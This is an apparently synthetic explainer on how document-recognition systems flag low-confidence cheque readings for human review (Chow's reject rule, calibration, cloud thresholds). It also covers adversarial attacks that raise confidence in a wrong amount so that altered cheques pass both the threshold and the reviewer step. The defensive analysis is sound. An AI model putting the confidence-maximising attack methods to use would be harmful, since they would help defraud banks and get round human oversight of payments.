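# Flagging low-confidence readings in document recognition, and the attacks that raise confidence to avoid it

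## What a document reader outputs and what an adversarial document is

Document recognition converts a picture of a document, such as a cheque, an invoice or a form, into text and numbers that other software can use. Its core technique, optical character recognition (OCR), makes mistakes, so companies that rely on it rarely accept every reading automatically. They flag some documents, which means sending them to a person or to a further check instead. One common rule flags a document when the model's confidence in its top reading, a score between 0 and 1, is low. Another flags it when two separate readings disagree. Both rules catch ordinary errors caused by things like smudges and bad handwriting, and they also catch some documents that someone has altered to cause a misreading. To avoid being flagged, an attacker can search for an alteration that makes the model confident in the wrong reading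 and makes both readings wrong in the same way.

Cheques are a useful example because each one states its amount twice, in digits (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) shows a cheque for $401 that commercial software read as $701 after the researchers changed a small number of pixels. We first follow an unaltered cheque for the same amount.

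### From the cheque to the candidate amounts

A scanner or phone camera turns the paper into a grid of pixels, each with a brightness or colour value. Phones have made this step less dependable. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (Halder, Tong and Wu, 2025), a paper from U.S. Bank, lists poor image quality and digital tampering among the risks that came with deposit by app.

The reader then reduces the image to black and white. The simplest method is a cut-off, such as turning every pixel at 128 or above on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 into 1 and the rest into 0. Balkanski and colleagues prepared the single-digit images in their experiments this way, though bank software may use something more elaborate. US banking standards also favour black and white. ANSI's *TIFF Image Format for Image Exchange* (2010) covers only black-and-white cheque images and leaves greyscale to a separate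 standard. The trade site BankersOnline gives the same restriction in its summary of the Federal Reserve's requirements, with a resolution of 200 to 240 dots per inch, so a cheque six inches wide is 1,200 to 1,440 pixels across. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *Check 21-Enabled Products Technical Information*, every image that passes through the Federal Reserve must also meet a set of quality tests, each with its own failure point. The tests that BankersOnline lists cover defects such as torn corners, skew and wrong dimensions, so a sharp, straight image with the wrong amount on it would pass them.

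Next the reader has to find the two amount fields, which is nearly trivial on cheques with a fixed layout. In *Open Annotations and Synthetic Data for Field Localisation in Indian Bank Cheques*, Gopinadhan (2026) tested a predictor that ignores the image and always returns each field's average position in the training cheques. On ten held-out cheques, its box for the courtesy amount overlapped the hand-drawn box by 0.86 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio (1997) observed that the amount on a business cheque is fairly easy to read but hard to find, because layouts vary, and that the reverse is true of personal cheques.

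Each strip of ink then goes to a recogniser. One built by Le Cun and colleagues, which went into commercial machines in 1996, first cuts the ink into pieces. Because a cut may fall in the wrong place, it keeps several ways of grouping the pieces into characters. A neural network compares each group with 95 printable characters and a junk class, and gives each match a penalty that is small for a well-formed character and large for a poor one. A grammar then discards the strings that do not form a valid amount, leaving a list of candidates, each with a total penalty. For a handwritten 401, the list might give 401 a low total and 701 and 407 higher ones. Many newer recognisers process a whole line at once without cutting it, but they can also produce a list of scored candidates.

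### How raw scores become a confidence

In the terms of machine learning the recogniser is a classifier: a function that takes an image and returns one number for each of a set of possible labels, here the candidate amounts. A neural network first produces these numbers as raw scores, also called logits, which can take any value. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

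pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score of candidate i, pᵢ is its probability, and m is the number of candidates. Suppose the document reader produces three candidates for the courtesy amount (the numbers in this example are invented).

| Candidate | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $401 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.867 |
| $701 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 |
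| $407 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.016 |

The top reading is $401, with a confidence of 0.867. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) calls this confidence the maximum softmax probability and describes it as a standard baseline for deciding when a model should decline to answer. The 1990s cheque reader computed a probability the same way, but used the negative of each candidate's total penalty instead of the raw score.

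Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 give the same three probabilities as 5, 3 and 1, even though such low scores may mean that the ink matches none of the candidates well. So a confidence of 0.867 measures how far the top candidate is ahead of its rivals, not how legible the strip is. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) separates the two, using the average of the two highest raw scores for how well the image fits any candidate and the gap between those scores for how far the top candidate is ahead.

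That gap is the logit margin. For the cheque above it is 5 − 3 = 2, which makes $401 about 7.4 times as probable as $701 (exp(2) ≈ 7.4). Some researchers prefer the margin to softmax confidence because scaling all raw scores by the same factor can change how confidence ranks images, but not how the margin ranks them. For example, a second cheque with raw scores of 5, 2.6 and 2.6 has a margin of 2.4, larger than the first cheque's, but its confidence is slightly lower (0.846 against 0.867) because softmax counts both runners-up. Doubling every raw score on both cheques changes neither reading, but it raises the second cheque's confidence to 0.984 and the first's to 0.982, reversing their order. The margins become 4.8 and 4, which keeps their order the same. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) recommends margins for this reason. With only two candidates, margin and confidence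 rank images identically.

In the last step, the program accepts or flags the reading. Under the threshold rule, the operator fixes a confidence threshold, and the program accepts readings at or above it and flags the rest. With a threshold of 0.80, it accepts the $401 reading. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) states the same rule for any score that might replace softmax confidence. Under the cross-check, a second model reads the legal amount, and the program accepts the cheque only if the two readings give the same sum. The commercial cheque systems that Balkanski and colleagues describe apply both rules, flagging mismatches and low confidence. If the second model reads "four hundred one" with enough confidence, the cheque passes without a person looking at it.

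### Adversarial documents

An adversarial document is a document image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misreads it but a person does not. A forger who turns the 4 on the cheque into a convincing 7 has committed ordinary fraud, because a bank clerk would also read $701. On an adversarial version, the clerk would still read $401. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this kind of attack evasion because the attacker changes the model's input but not the trained model.

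Attacks differ in what they aim for. In an untargeted attack any wrong reading will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong reading, the target reading, such as $701. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, and k for the largest difference the attacker allows between them. The two aims then become two optimisation problems:

- untargeted: choose x′ to minimise the model's score for the correct reading, subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ k
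- targeted: choose x′ to maximise the model's score for the target reading, subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ k

Song and Shmatikov (2018) first demonstrated an adversarial attack on text recognition in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*. They had full access to Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, and altered greyscale images of printed words so that it would output each word's antonym, such as "fire" when the printed word was "hire". In most of the 16 fonts they tested, the attack worked on more than 90% of 120 word pairs.

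Full access makes the search much easier, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate, for every pixel at once, which direction of change raises the target's score and how steeply. An attacker who sees only the scores has to work by trial and error, changing the image, resubmitting it and checking whether the probabilities moved the right way. The search is hardest for an attacker who sees only the final reading. As long as that reading stays at $401, the attacker learns almost nothing about how close the last attempt came.

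NIST calls full access white-box. It groups the other two levels as black-box, since a query to a deployed model may return either labels or confidences. Between white-box and black-box it places a range of gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. The attack on cheque software used scores. Balkanski and colleagues had licensed the programs, which output a confidence with each reading, but only for a short list of the most probable amounts.

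### Why black-and-white images are a special case

An attacker can alter a greyscale image by changing thousands of pixels by a step or two each on the 0-to-255 scale. A person notices nothing, but the small effects can add up inside the model. Converting the image to black and white removes most of these changes. A pixel that goes from 200 to 203, for example, stays above the cut-off, so the recogniser still receives a 1. Researchers have therefore studied this conversion as a defence.

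An attacker can change a black-and-white pixel only by flipping it from black to white or the reverse, and a single white dot in the middle of a pen stroke stands out. Balkanski and colleagues therefore allowed changes only along the boundary between ink and background, where a flip looks like a slight roughness in the stroke. This takes a few more flips but makes the result much less noticeable.

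The natural measure of change is therefore the number of pixels at which two images differ, called the L0 distance. The pixel budget is the largest L0 distance the attacker may use, and it corresponds to k in the two problems above. Balkanski and colleagues set the budget at one fifth of the average number of foreground pixels per character. If the three digits of 401 averaged 150 foreground pixels each, the budget for the whole strip would be 30. L0 distance is a rough guide to what a person would notice, since it is the same for 30 flipped pixels along the edges of the digits as for 30 specks scattered over the background.

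Even if an attacker may change only a few pixels, there are too many combinations to try them all. An image of a single digit, 28 pixels on each side, has 784 pixels, and there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to flip exactly seven of them. The usual greyscale methods are little help because they rely on many tiny steps, which rounding back to black and white erases.

There is also no budget of pixel flips that is enough against every possible model. Balkanski and colleagues proved that for images of d pixels and m classes, there is a simple linear classifier under which every class contains at least one image whose reading stays the same after any d/4 − √(2d ln m)/2 flips. For ten digits and 784 pixels, that is about 166 flips, more than a fifth of the image. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists, not that it could read handwriting, and it covers only the most robust image in each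 class. Their attacks on trained digit recognisers succeeded with far fewer flips.

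## How a confidence threshold sends documents to a person

The program in the example above accepted the $401 reading because its confidence, 0.867, was over the threshold of 0.80. Whether 0.80 was a sensible threshold depends on how much a wrong amount costs the bank and how much it costs to have a person check the reading. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide, given the costs of errors and of declining. Chow was then at Burroughs, which made business machines, and the paper's practical example is a machine that reads magnetic-ink digits on business documents. Chow returned to the subject at IBM in 1970, and Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

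### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the top reading is correct, E the cost of accepting a wrong reading, and R the cost of a review. Accepting a correct reading costs nothing. If the program accepts the reading, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it flags the document, the cost is R, however good the reading was. So flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E

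Because p is unknown, the program compares the model's confidence with a threshold of 1 − R/E instead. If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $25, the threshold is 1 − 0.50/25 = 0.98. At that confidence, the expected loss from accepting a reading is 2% of $25, or $0.50, the same as the cost of a review. The confidence of the $401 reading is far below the threshold. Accepting it would cost $3.33 on average (0.133 × $25), so the program should flag it. The earlier threshold of 0.80 would be right only if an error cost five times as much as a review, or $2.50 here.

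Chow mentioned another way to identify doubtful readings, which is to flag a character when the second-best match's score is more than a set fraction of the best match's score. But Chow proved that if the probabilities are right, a threshold on the highest probability lets through at least as few errors as any other rule that flags the same share of characters.

The simple formula treats all errors as equally serious. The more general 1957 version gives each kind of misreading its own weight, since, in Chow's example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9. This matters a great deal for amounts. If the program accepts $401, the payment is wrong by $300 when the cheque's true amount is $701, but by only $6 when it is $407. Using the probabilities from the earlier table (0.117 for $701 and 0.016 for $407), and counting the whole difference as the loss, the expected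 loss from accepting $401 is about $35. A bank that uses a single threshold for all cheques averages over such cases.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers get a fraction q of flagged documents wrong, a review costs R + qE on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − R/E − q. If they get one in 200 wrong, the threshold in the example falls from 0.98 to 0.975.

### The trade-off between errors and reviews

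A higher threshold means fewer errors and more reviews. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the exchange for a simple case in which a machine takes one measurement of a character and has to choose between two equally common classes, which we can call 4 and 7. The measurements for each class follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. If the centres of the curves are four standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas and the costs above give these results for 1,000 characters:

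| Confidence threshold | Flagged | Errors accepted | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (nothing flagged) | 0 | 22.8 | $569 |
| 0.90 | 68 | 5.4 | $169 |
| 0.98 | 151 | 1.5 | $112 |
| 0.999 | 392 | 0.1 | $199 |

Having a person review all 1,000 would cost $500. The cheapest threshold is 0.98, as the formula predicts. Raising it to 0.999 removes most of the few remaining errors but flags another 241 characters.

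Chow showed that this pattern is general. When a threshold near 0.90 is raised slightly, about one in ten of the readings added to the review queue is wrong, so 100 extra reviews catch about ten errors. Near 0.999, it takes about 1,000 extra reviews to catch one. The threshold also limits the error rate. If every accepted reading has at least a 0.98 probability of being correct, then on average no more than 2% of accepted readings are wrong. The actual rate is usually lower, about 0.2% in the table, because most accepted readings are well above the threshold.

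By the same reasoning, adding up how far each accepted reading's confidence falls short of 1 gives an estimate of the number of errors, without anyone having to find them. A thousand accepted readings, each with a confidence of 0.995, should contain about five errors. Chow considered this useful because counting rejected characters is easy, while finding the errors among accepted ones usually takes human inspection.

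For automatic cheque reading to pay for itself, banks in the 1990s needed a machine to read at least half of the cheques correctly with no more than 1% errors, leaving up to 49% for people. The reader that Le Cun and colleagues built was one of the first to meet this condition on a representative mixture of business and personal cheques. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, made errors on 1% and flagged 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly and flagged 31% at the same error rate, so the new reader cut reviews by almost half. At the invented costs used above, the new reader would cost 33.5 cents a cheque, compared with 49.5 cents for a system that only just met the banks' condition and 50 cents for having a person read every cheque.

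Those results are three decades old, and current recognisers are much better. Human review is still the main running cost of a high threshold. An attacker could also exploit the review step by lowering the confidence of many documents to overwhelm the reviewers.

### From characters to a whole field

A bank needs every digit of an amount to be right. If the recogniser scores complete amounts, as in the $401 example, softmax gives the confidence of the whole field directly. Many recognisers instead score each character or word separately, so the system has to combine those scores into one score for the field.

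Suppose the three digits of 401 each have a confidence of 0.99. One method multiplies them, which gives 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970. Another takes the lowest, which gives 0.99. With a threshold of 0.98, the first method flags the cheque and the second accepts it.

The product is correct if errors in different characters are independent. On real documents they often aren't, because a blurred scan or unusual handwriting can affect all the digits at once. The minimum is correct only if the other digits are never wrong when the lowest-scoring one is right. If the character scores are accurate, the true probability that the whole field is right is at most the minimum and at least 1 minus the sum of the characters' error probabilities, which here is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The product is therefore close to the lowest possible value, and the minimum is the highest. The gap between them grows with the length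 of the field. For ten characters at 0.99 each, the product is 0.904 and the minimum is still 0.99.

Neither method accounts for errors made before the characters are scored. A recogniser can correctly read three digits from the wrong part of the cheque, or cut the ink in the wrong place and read the pieces with high confidence. Le Cun and colleagues' cheque reader therefore added penalties to each candidate's total for a doubtful field position and doubtful cuts.

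A third option is to train a separate model to estimate whether the field was read correctly. Its inputs can include the character scores, the length of the field and the quality of the image. From past readings that people have marked as right or wrong, it can learn that blurred images make errors cluster, which neither formula can account for. But it needs enough errors to learn from, and a good recogniser produces few.

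Commercial services handle the levels differently. In Microsoft's Document Intelligence, a custom model's field score reflects confidence in the position of the value, while a separate word score covers the transcription. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* therefore advises customers to check both and combine them, although the field score for custom models has included word scores since the software version dated 30 November 2024. The guide also describes tables in which a cell has high confidence but its row has low confidence, because other cells in the row may be wrong. It can be unclear where a score comes from when a service uses a generative model, which writes out the fields as text.

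### Why calibration matters

Chow's rule needs probabilities, and a model's confidence is not automatically a probability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 98% of the readings it scores at 0.98 are correct. Microsoft explains its scores this way, saying that a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. To test a model's calibration, an operator can run it on documents with known contents, group the readings by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its readings that were correct.

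If readings with a confidence of 0.98 are correct only 94% of the time, accepting one costs $1.50 on average in the example above, three times the cost of a review, but the program would still accept them all. If the model is underconfident instead, the bank pays people to confirm amounts that it had read correctly.

The rule can tolerate some kinds of miscalibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If a model is overconfident but a higher score still always means a higher chance of being right, the operator can correct for the overconfidence by raising the threshold.

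This is also why softmax confidence can be useful without being calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the top softmax probability tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, even though the value can be misleading as a probability. Their method became the standard baseline mentioned earlier.

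A single threshold works less well when the miscalibration varies between kinds of reading. A recogniser might be too confident about 7s and not confident enough about 4s, for example. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its experiments used satellite and aerial data rather than documents, but the same problem could arise with digits.

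In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call systems of this design dependent rejectors because the decision to flag depends on the model's own output. They note that such a system is easy to add to an existing model but can only be as good as the confidence score it uses.

### Thresholds in current services

The large cloud companies let customers choose the threshold, and their guidance varies with the use. AWS's *Best Practices* for Textract, Amazon's document reader, suggests that a threshold might be as low as 50% for archives of handwritten notes, while business processes involving financial decisions might need 90% or higher. By Chow's rule, a 50% threshold suits errors that cost twice as much as a review, and a 90% threshold suits errors that cost ten times as much. If a review costs $0.50, 90% is right when an error costs only $5. For a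 cheque misread by $300, the threshold would be 99.8%.

AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, which covers a sample document system, recommends a lower starting threshold of 0.8. It also advises customers to begin between 0.8 and 0.9 and adjust the threshold to the accuracy they need. Customers can set different thresholds for different fields. In an older AWS walkthrough, *Using Amazon Textract with Amazon Augmented AI for processing critical documents*, the system sends a form to a person if the mailing address is missing or its confidence is below 99%, but uses a 90% threshold for everything else. The system can also send a random sample of forms for review regardless of confidence, so the operator can directly measure how many accepted readings are wrong.

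By default, Google's Document AI uses the confidence threshold that gives the highest F1 score on test documents, according to Google Cloud's *Evaluate performance*. F1 gives equal weight to precision, the share of the model's accepted readings that are right, and recall, the share of the true values that it finds. It doesn't account for the harm an error does or the work a review takes. Accepting one more reading raises F1 whenever that reading's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold with the highest F1 is never above about 0.5 for a calibrated model and a large test set. That may suit a search index, but it is far too low for payments. Customers can change the threshold with a slider, and the guide notes that a higher one generally gives higher precision and lower recall.

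Where accuracy is critical, Microsoft suggests using confidence to decide whether to accept a prediction or flag it for human review. It also advises aiming for close to 100% with financial or medical records, but that target applies to the accuracy score a custom model receives after training, not confidence.

Google and Amazon have been withdrawing from running the review step themselves. Google planned to end its review service after 16 January 2025, and Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* refers customers to partner firms. Amazon closed its equivalent service, Augmented AI, to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Customers can still send low-confidence documents to people, but more of them now have to build or buy a system to do so.

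### What the reviewer sees

In the AWS sample system, a reviewer claims a document from a queue. The screen shows the page image on the left and the extracted values in editable boxes on the right. An outline on the image marks where each value came from, and the value's confidence appears in green if it meets the threshold and in red if it doesn't. The reviewer corrects any mistakes and marks each section as complete, and the system records who changed what.

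Suppose an attacker has altered the cheque so that the model reads $701, and the program has flagged it. The reviewer sees "701" in the box, probably in red, next to a picture of a cheque for $401. The attacker's changes are too small to mislead a person, so the reviewer reads $401 and corrects the value. The attack fails even though the reviewer has little reason to suspect one, since the misreading looks like any other recognition error. Unless someone looks for patterns in the corrections, the bank may not learn that anyone tried.

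Errors can still get through review. The box already contains the model's answer, and a tired reviewer may confirm it without looking closely at the image. The AWS system also has a filter that shows only the fields below the threshold. If an illegible date sends a page to review, this filter will hide an altered amount that has high confidence. Administrators can also skip all the remaining reviews of a document, for instance to clear a backlog, and then nobody compares the values with the page.

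### Why the threshold catches some attacks

Whether a reviewer sees an altered cheque depends on the model's confidence in the wrong reading, which depends on the attacker's goal. A minimum-change attack makes the smallest alteration that changes the reading, so the wrong reading's score is only slightly above the next highest.

The cheque for $401 started with raw scores of 5 for $401, 3 for $701 and 1 for $407. Suppose the attacker flips pixels one at a time, each flip lowering the first score a little and raising the second. At some point the scores might be 3.9 for $401 and 4.1 for $701, with $407 still at 1. The attack stops there because the top reading is now $701, which meets its criterion for success. But softmax gives the new reading a confidence of only 0.54, against 0.44 for the correct one. A threshold of 0.80, 0.90 or 0.98 would flag the cheque, but the 0.50 that AWS suggests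 for some archives would not.

The result doesn't depend much on these particular numbers. When two readings are tied for first place, neither can have a probability above 0.5. A single flip can put the wrong reading ahead, but only by as much as it changes the gap between the two scores. If no flip changes that gap by more than 0.5, the attack ends with a logit margin of at most 0.5 and a confidence of at most 0.62. To reach 0.98 against a single rival, the wrong reading would need a margin of 3.9.

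Chow's example with two bell curves expresses the same effect as a distance. The boundary between 4 and 7 is halfway between the centres of the curves, two standard deviations from each. With a threshold of 0.98, the program flags every measurement within 0.97 standard deviations of the boundary. If an attacker moves a typical 4 just past the boundary, the measurement is in the middle of this band and the program still flags it. To get past the band, the attacker would have to move the measurement 2.97 standard deviations instead of 2, almost 50% farther.

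The threshold stops minimum-change attacks because they are designed to do only enough to change the reading, which leaves confidence low. A confidence-maximising attack keeps going after the reading has changed, so it can raise confidence above the threshold and avoid review by a person.

Chow's rule doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of attack, because it was designed for another problem. Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for a model to decline a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart, and novel when it is too different from the training examples. A threshold on softmax confidence mainly deals with ambiguity, since that confidence measures how far the top reading is ahead of the alternatives. But Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples under novelty.

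The 1957 paper assumes that the statistics of its errors are known, and it considers errors caused by worn printing and noise in the machine. Operators today use test documents to estimate how often readings at each confidence level are correct, and the errors in those documents come from smudges, bad scans and difficult handwriting. In neither case had anyone altered the documents to obtain a high score. A model may be right 99 times out of 100 on such documents when its confidence is 0.99, but that rate doesn't apply to a cheque that an attacker kept altering until the model misread it at 0.99. That reading is wrong, yet Chow's method would add only 0.01 to the estimated number of errors.

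## Why an attack that raises confidence passes the threshold

The attack on the $401 cheque stopped as soon as the model read $701, at a confidence of only 0.54. An attacker allowed to flip more pixels can continue, and each further flip can increase $701's lead over $401.

### The two objectives

As before, x is the original image, x′ the altered one and k the largest difference the attacker allows. Let margin(x′) be the raw score of the target reading minus the highest raw score of any other reading. It is negative on the original image and becomes positive when the model gives the target reading. The two kinds of attack then solve these problems:

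- minimum-change: choose x′ to minimise distance(x, x′), subject to margin(x′) > 0
- confidence-maximising: choose x′ to maximise margin(x′), subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ k

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) traces the confidence-maximising objective to work on malicious PDF files. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for such files and tried to fool it. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity made it robust. Battista Biggio's group thought the attack was too weak because it suited linear classifiers. A gradient can also show which features to change in a nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov then worked with Biggio's group on *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which used gradients to find files that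 a detector would call harmless with the highest possible confidence, within a limit on the number of changes. The attack evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.

They also altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier read it as a 7. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, as few as five modifications to a PDF file were enough to evade one family of classifiers. The plain search had little success against neural networks. It did much better once the researchers added a term that kept the altered file away from regions with few known examples, at least when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

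The minimum-change objective became better known through separate work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. To find out what image networks had learned, they looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction. They expected visible changes to the objects in the pictures, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Many researchers then assumed that an adversarial example has to be as close to the original as possible, which Biggio and Roli call the main misconception about such attacks. The size of the smallest change is a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who can make larger changes will usually prefer a more confident error.

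They recommend limiting how much an attack may change the input, running the strongest attack within that limit, and repeating this with larger limits to see how accuracy falls. In one example, they altered a picture of laundry detergent until a robot's vision system, which recognises 28 kinds of object, classified it as a cup. With a large enough change, the network's internal features for the detergent were indistinguishable from those for a real cup, although the picture still looked nothing like one. The network's final layer computes confidence from those features, so it would be as confident about the altered picture as about a real cup.

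Carlini and Wagner (2017) combined the two objectives in one attack. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty, which *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) writes in this form:

penalty = max(highest other raw score − target's raw score, −κ)

The penalty falls as the target reading catches up with the others and overtakes them, until it leads by κ (kappa). After that, the attack can improve its total only by making the change smaller. The constant c balances the lead against the size of the change. With κ at 0, this is a minimum-change attack. With κ at 3.9, the attack searches for the smallest change that gives the wrong reading a confidence of 0.98 against a single rival. A higher κ produces larger distortions, according to the *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a software library for testing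 models against attacks.

*Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) applies the same idea to models that choose between two answers. An altered image counts as a success only if the wrong answer's raw score exceeds the right answer's by more than a set amount. If the search can't find such an image, it returns a failure. Biggio and Roli credit Carlini and Wagner's work with showing that several defences designed against minimum-change attacks failed against high-confidence ones.

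### What two more pixels can do

Suppose a recogniser chooses between two readings of a digit, 4 and 7, and computes each raw score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. Because this model is linear, flipping a particular pixel always changes the margin between the two scores by the same amount. The image shows a 4, and the score for 4 is ahead by 6. The attacker can flip many pixels, each of which moves the margin by 1 in favour of the 7.

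| Pixels flipped | Leading digit | Lead | Confidence in leading digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 6 | tie | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 7 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 13 | 7 | 7 | 0.999 |

A minimum-change attack stops at seven flips, and a threshold of 0.95 flags the result. With two more flips, the attack passes. To reach a threshold t, the attacker needs 6 + ln(t/(1 − t)) flips, rounded up. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the permitted chance of error to a tenth, but the attacker needs only two more flips (13 instead of 11).

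In real recognisers, some pixels affect the margin more than others, and an attacker will flip the most effective ones first. Suppose the first flip moves the margin by 1 and each later flip has 10% less effect than the one before. Nine flips change the reading, but reaching a confidence of 0.95 takes 22. All the flips together can't move the margin by more than 10, so the 7 never leads by more than 4. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore stop this attack, however many pixels it flips.

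Extra candidates also help the defender. If the 7 scores 3 higher than each of the nine other digits, its confidence is only 0.69, because softmax includes all nine in the denominator. A lead of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 only when all but one of the other digits score far lower than the 7.

Larger raw scores help the attacker. If every raw score in the example doubles, the 4 starts with a lead of 12 and each flip reduces that lead by 2. Changing the reading still takes seven flips, but the seventh now gives the 7 a confidence of 0.88, and the eighth raises it to 0.98, which passes a threshold of 0.95.

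In a network with several layers, the effect of one flip also depends on the others. Two flips that do little separately may do a lot together, so an attacker who always takes the best single flip may miss a better combination. But networks consist largely of linear parts, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that models built this way behave reasonably only very close to their training data. As an altered image moves away from those data, the model's confidence need not fall.

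Measurements on ordinary image networks resemble the simple example more than the version in which flips lose their effect. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95% of unaltered images correctly but none after a strong standard attack, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.89%. An average that high means at least 57% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.95 or more. The figure doesn't carry over directly to black-and-white documents, because an attacker can adjust every pixel of a colour image slightly.

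### One search for every threshold

In *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot argued that an attacker doesn't need to know the bank's threshold. The attacker can look for the image within their budget that the model misreads with the highest confidence. If that confidence is 0.97, the image passes a threshold of 0.95. It fails a threshold of 0.98, but so does every other misread image within the budget, since none has a higher confidence.

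A companion report, *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), limits the argument to thresholds of at least one half. Any reading with a probability above one half is the top reading, so an attacker only has to raise the wrong reading's probability. With a lower threshold, this can fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.41 and the correct reading is $401. One altered image might give $701 a probability of 0.45 and $401 a probability of 0.50, so the model still reads it correctly. Another might give $701 a probability of 0.42 and $401 a probability of 0.40, so the wrong reading passes even though its probability is lower than in the first image. Thresholds for payments are well above one half, so this exception matters little there.

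Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot also found that existing untargeted attacks tend to understate how vulnerable a model with a threshold is. An untargeted attack can reduce confidence in the correct reading to almost zero but leave two wrong readings at 0.49 each, so any threshold above 0.5 flags the result. Their procedure, MaxConfidence, runs a separate search for each wrong reading and keeps the most confident result. A single digit has nine wrong readings and so requires nine searches, but an attacker who only wants the amount read as $701 needs one. According to CleverHans, if the underlying search is optimal, the procedure gives the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5.

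The researchers proposed plotting a model's success rate against its failure rate. A success is an unaltered image that the model reads correctly with enough confidence to be accepted. A failure is an attacked image that the model misreads with enough confidence to be accepted. Each confidence threshold gives one point on the curve, with the success rate on the vertical axis and the failure rate on the horizontal axis, so a good model's curve is close to the upper left corner.

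We can use the linear recogniser to show how such a curve arises. Suppose an attacker copies ten genuine documents, whose correct readings lead by 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12, and alters each copy.

| Threshold | Honest documents accepted | Wrong readings accepted, 6 flips | Wrong readings accepted, 12 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
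| 0.99 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker produces ten images for each budget, and every row of the table uses the same ten. The defender chooses a row afterwards. With a budget of six flips, a threshold of 0.98 stops every attack and requires one extra review. With twelve flips, the only threshold in the table that stops every attack also sends seven of the ten unattacked documents to a person.

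Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences could do well by this measure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR-10. They proved that their attack is optimal against linear models, but against other models its strength depends on how good the search is.

### What a search can miss

The argument concerns the most confident error within the budget, but a real search may find only a less confident one. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but when an attack fails, another might still succeed. The model's measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound on the true one, as Goodfellow points out. If 2% of wrong readings pass a threshold of 0.98 in a test, the best possible attack would get at least 2% past it.

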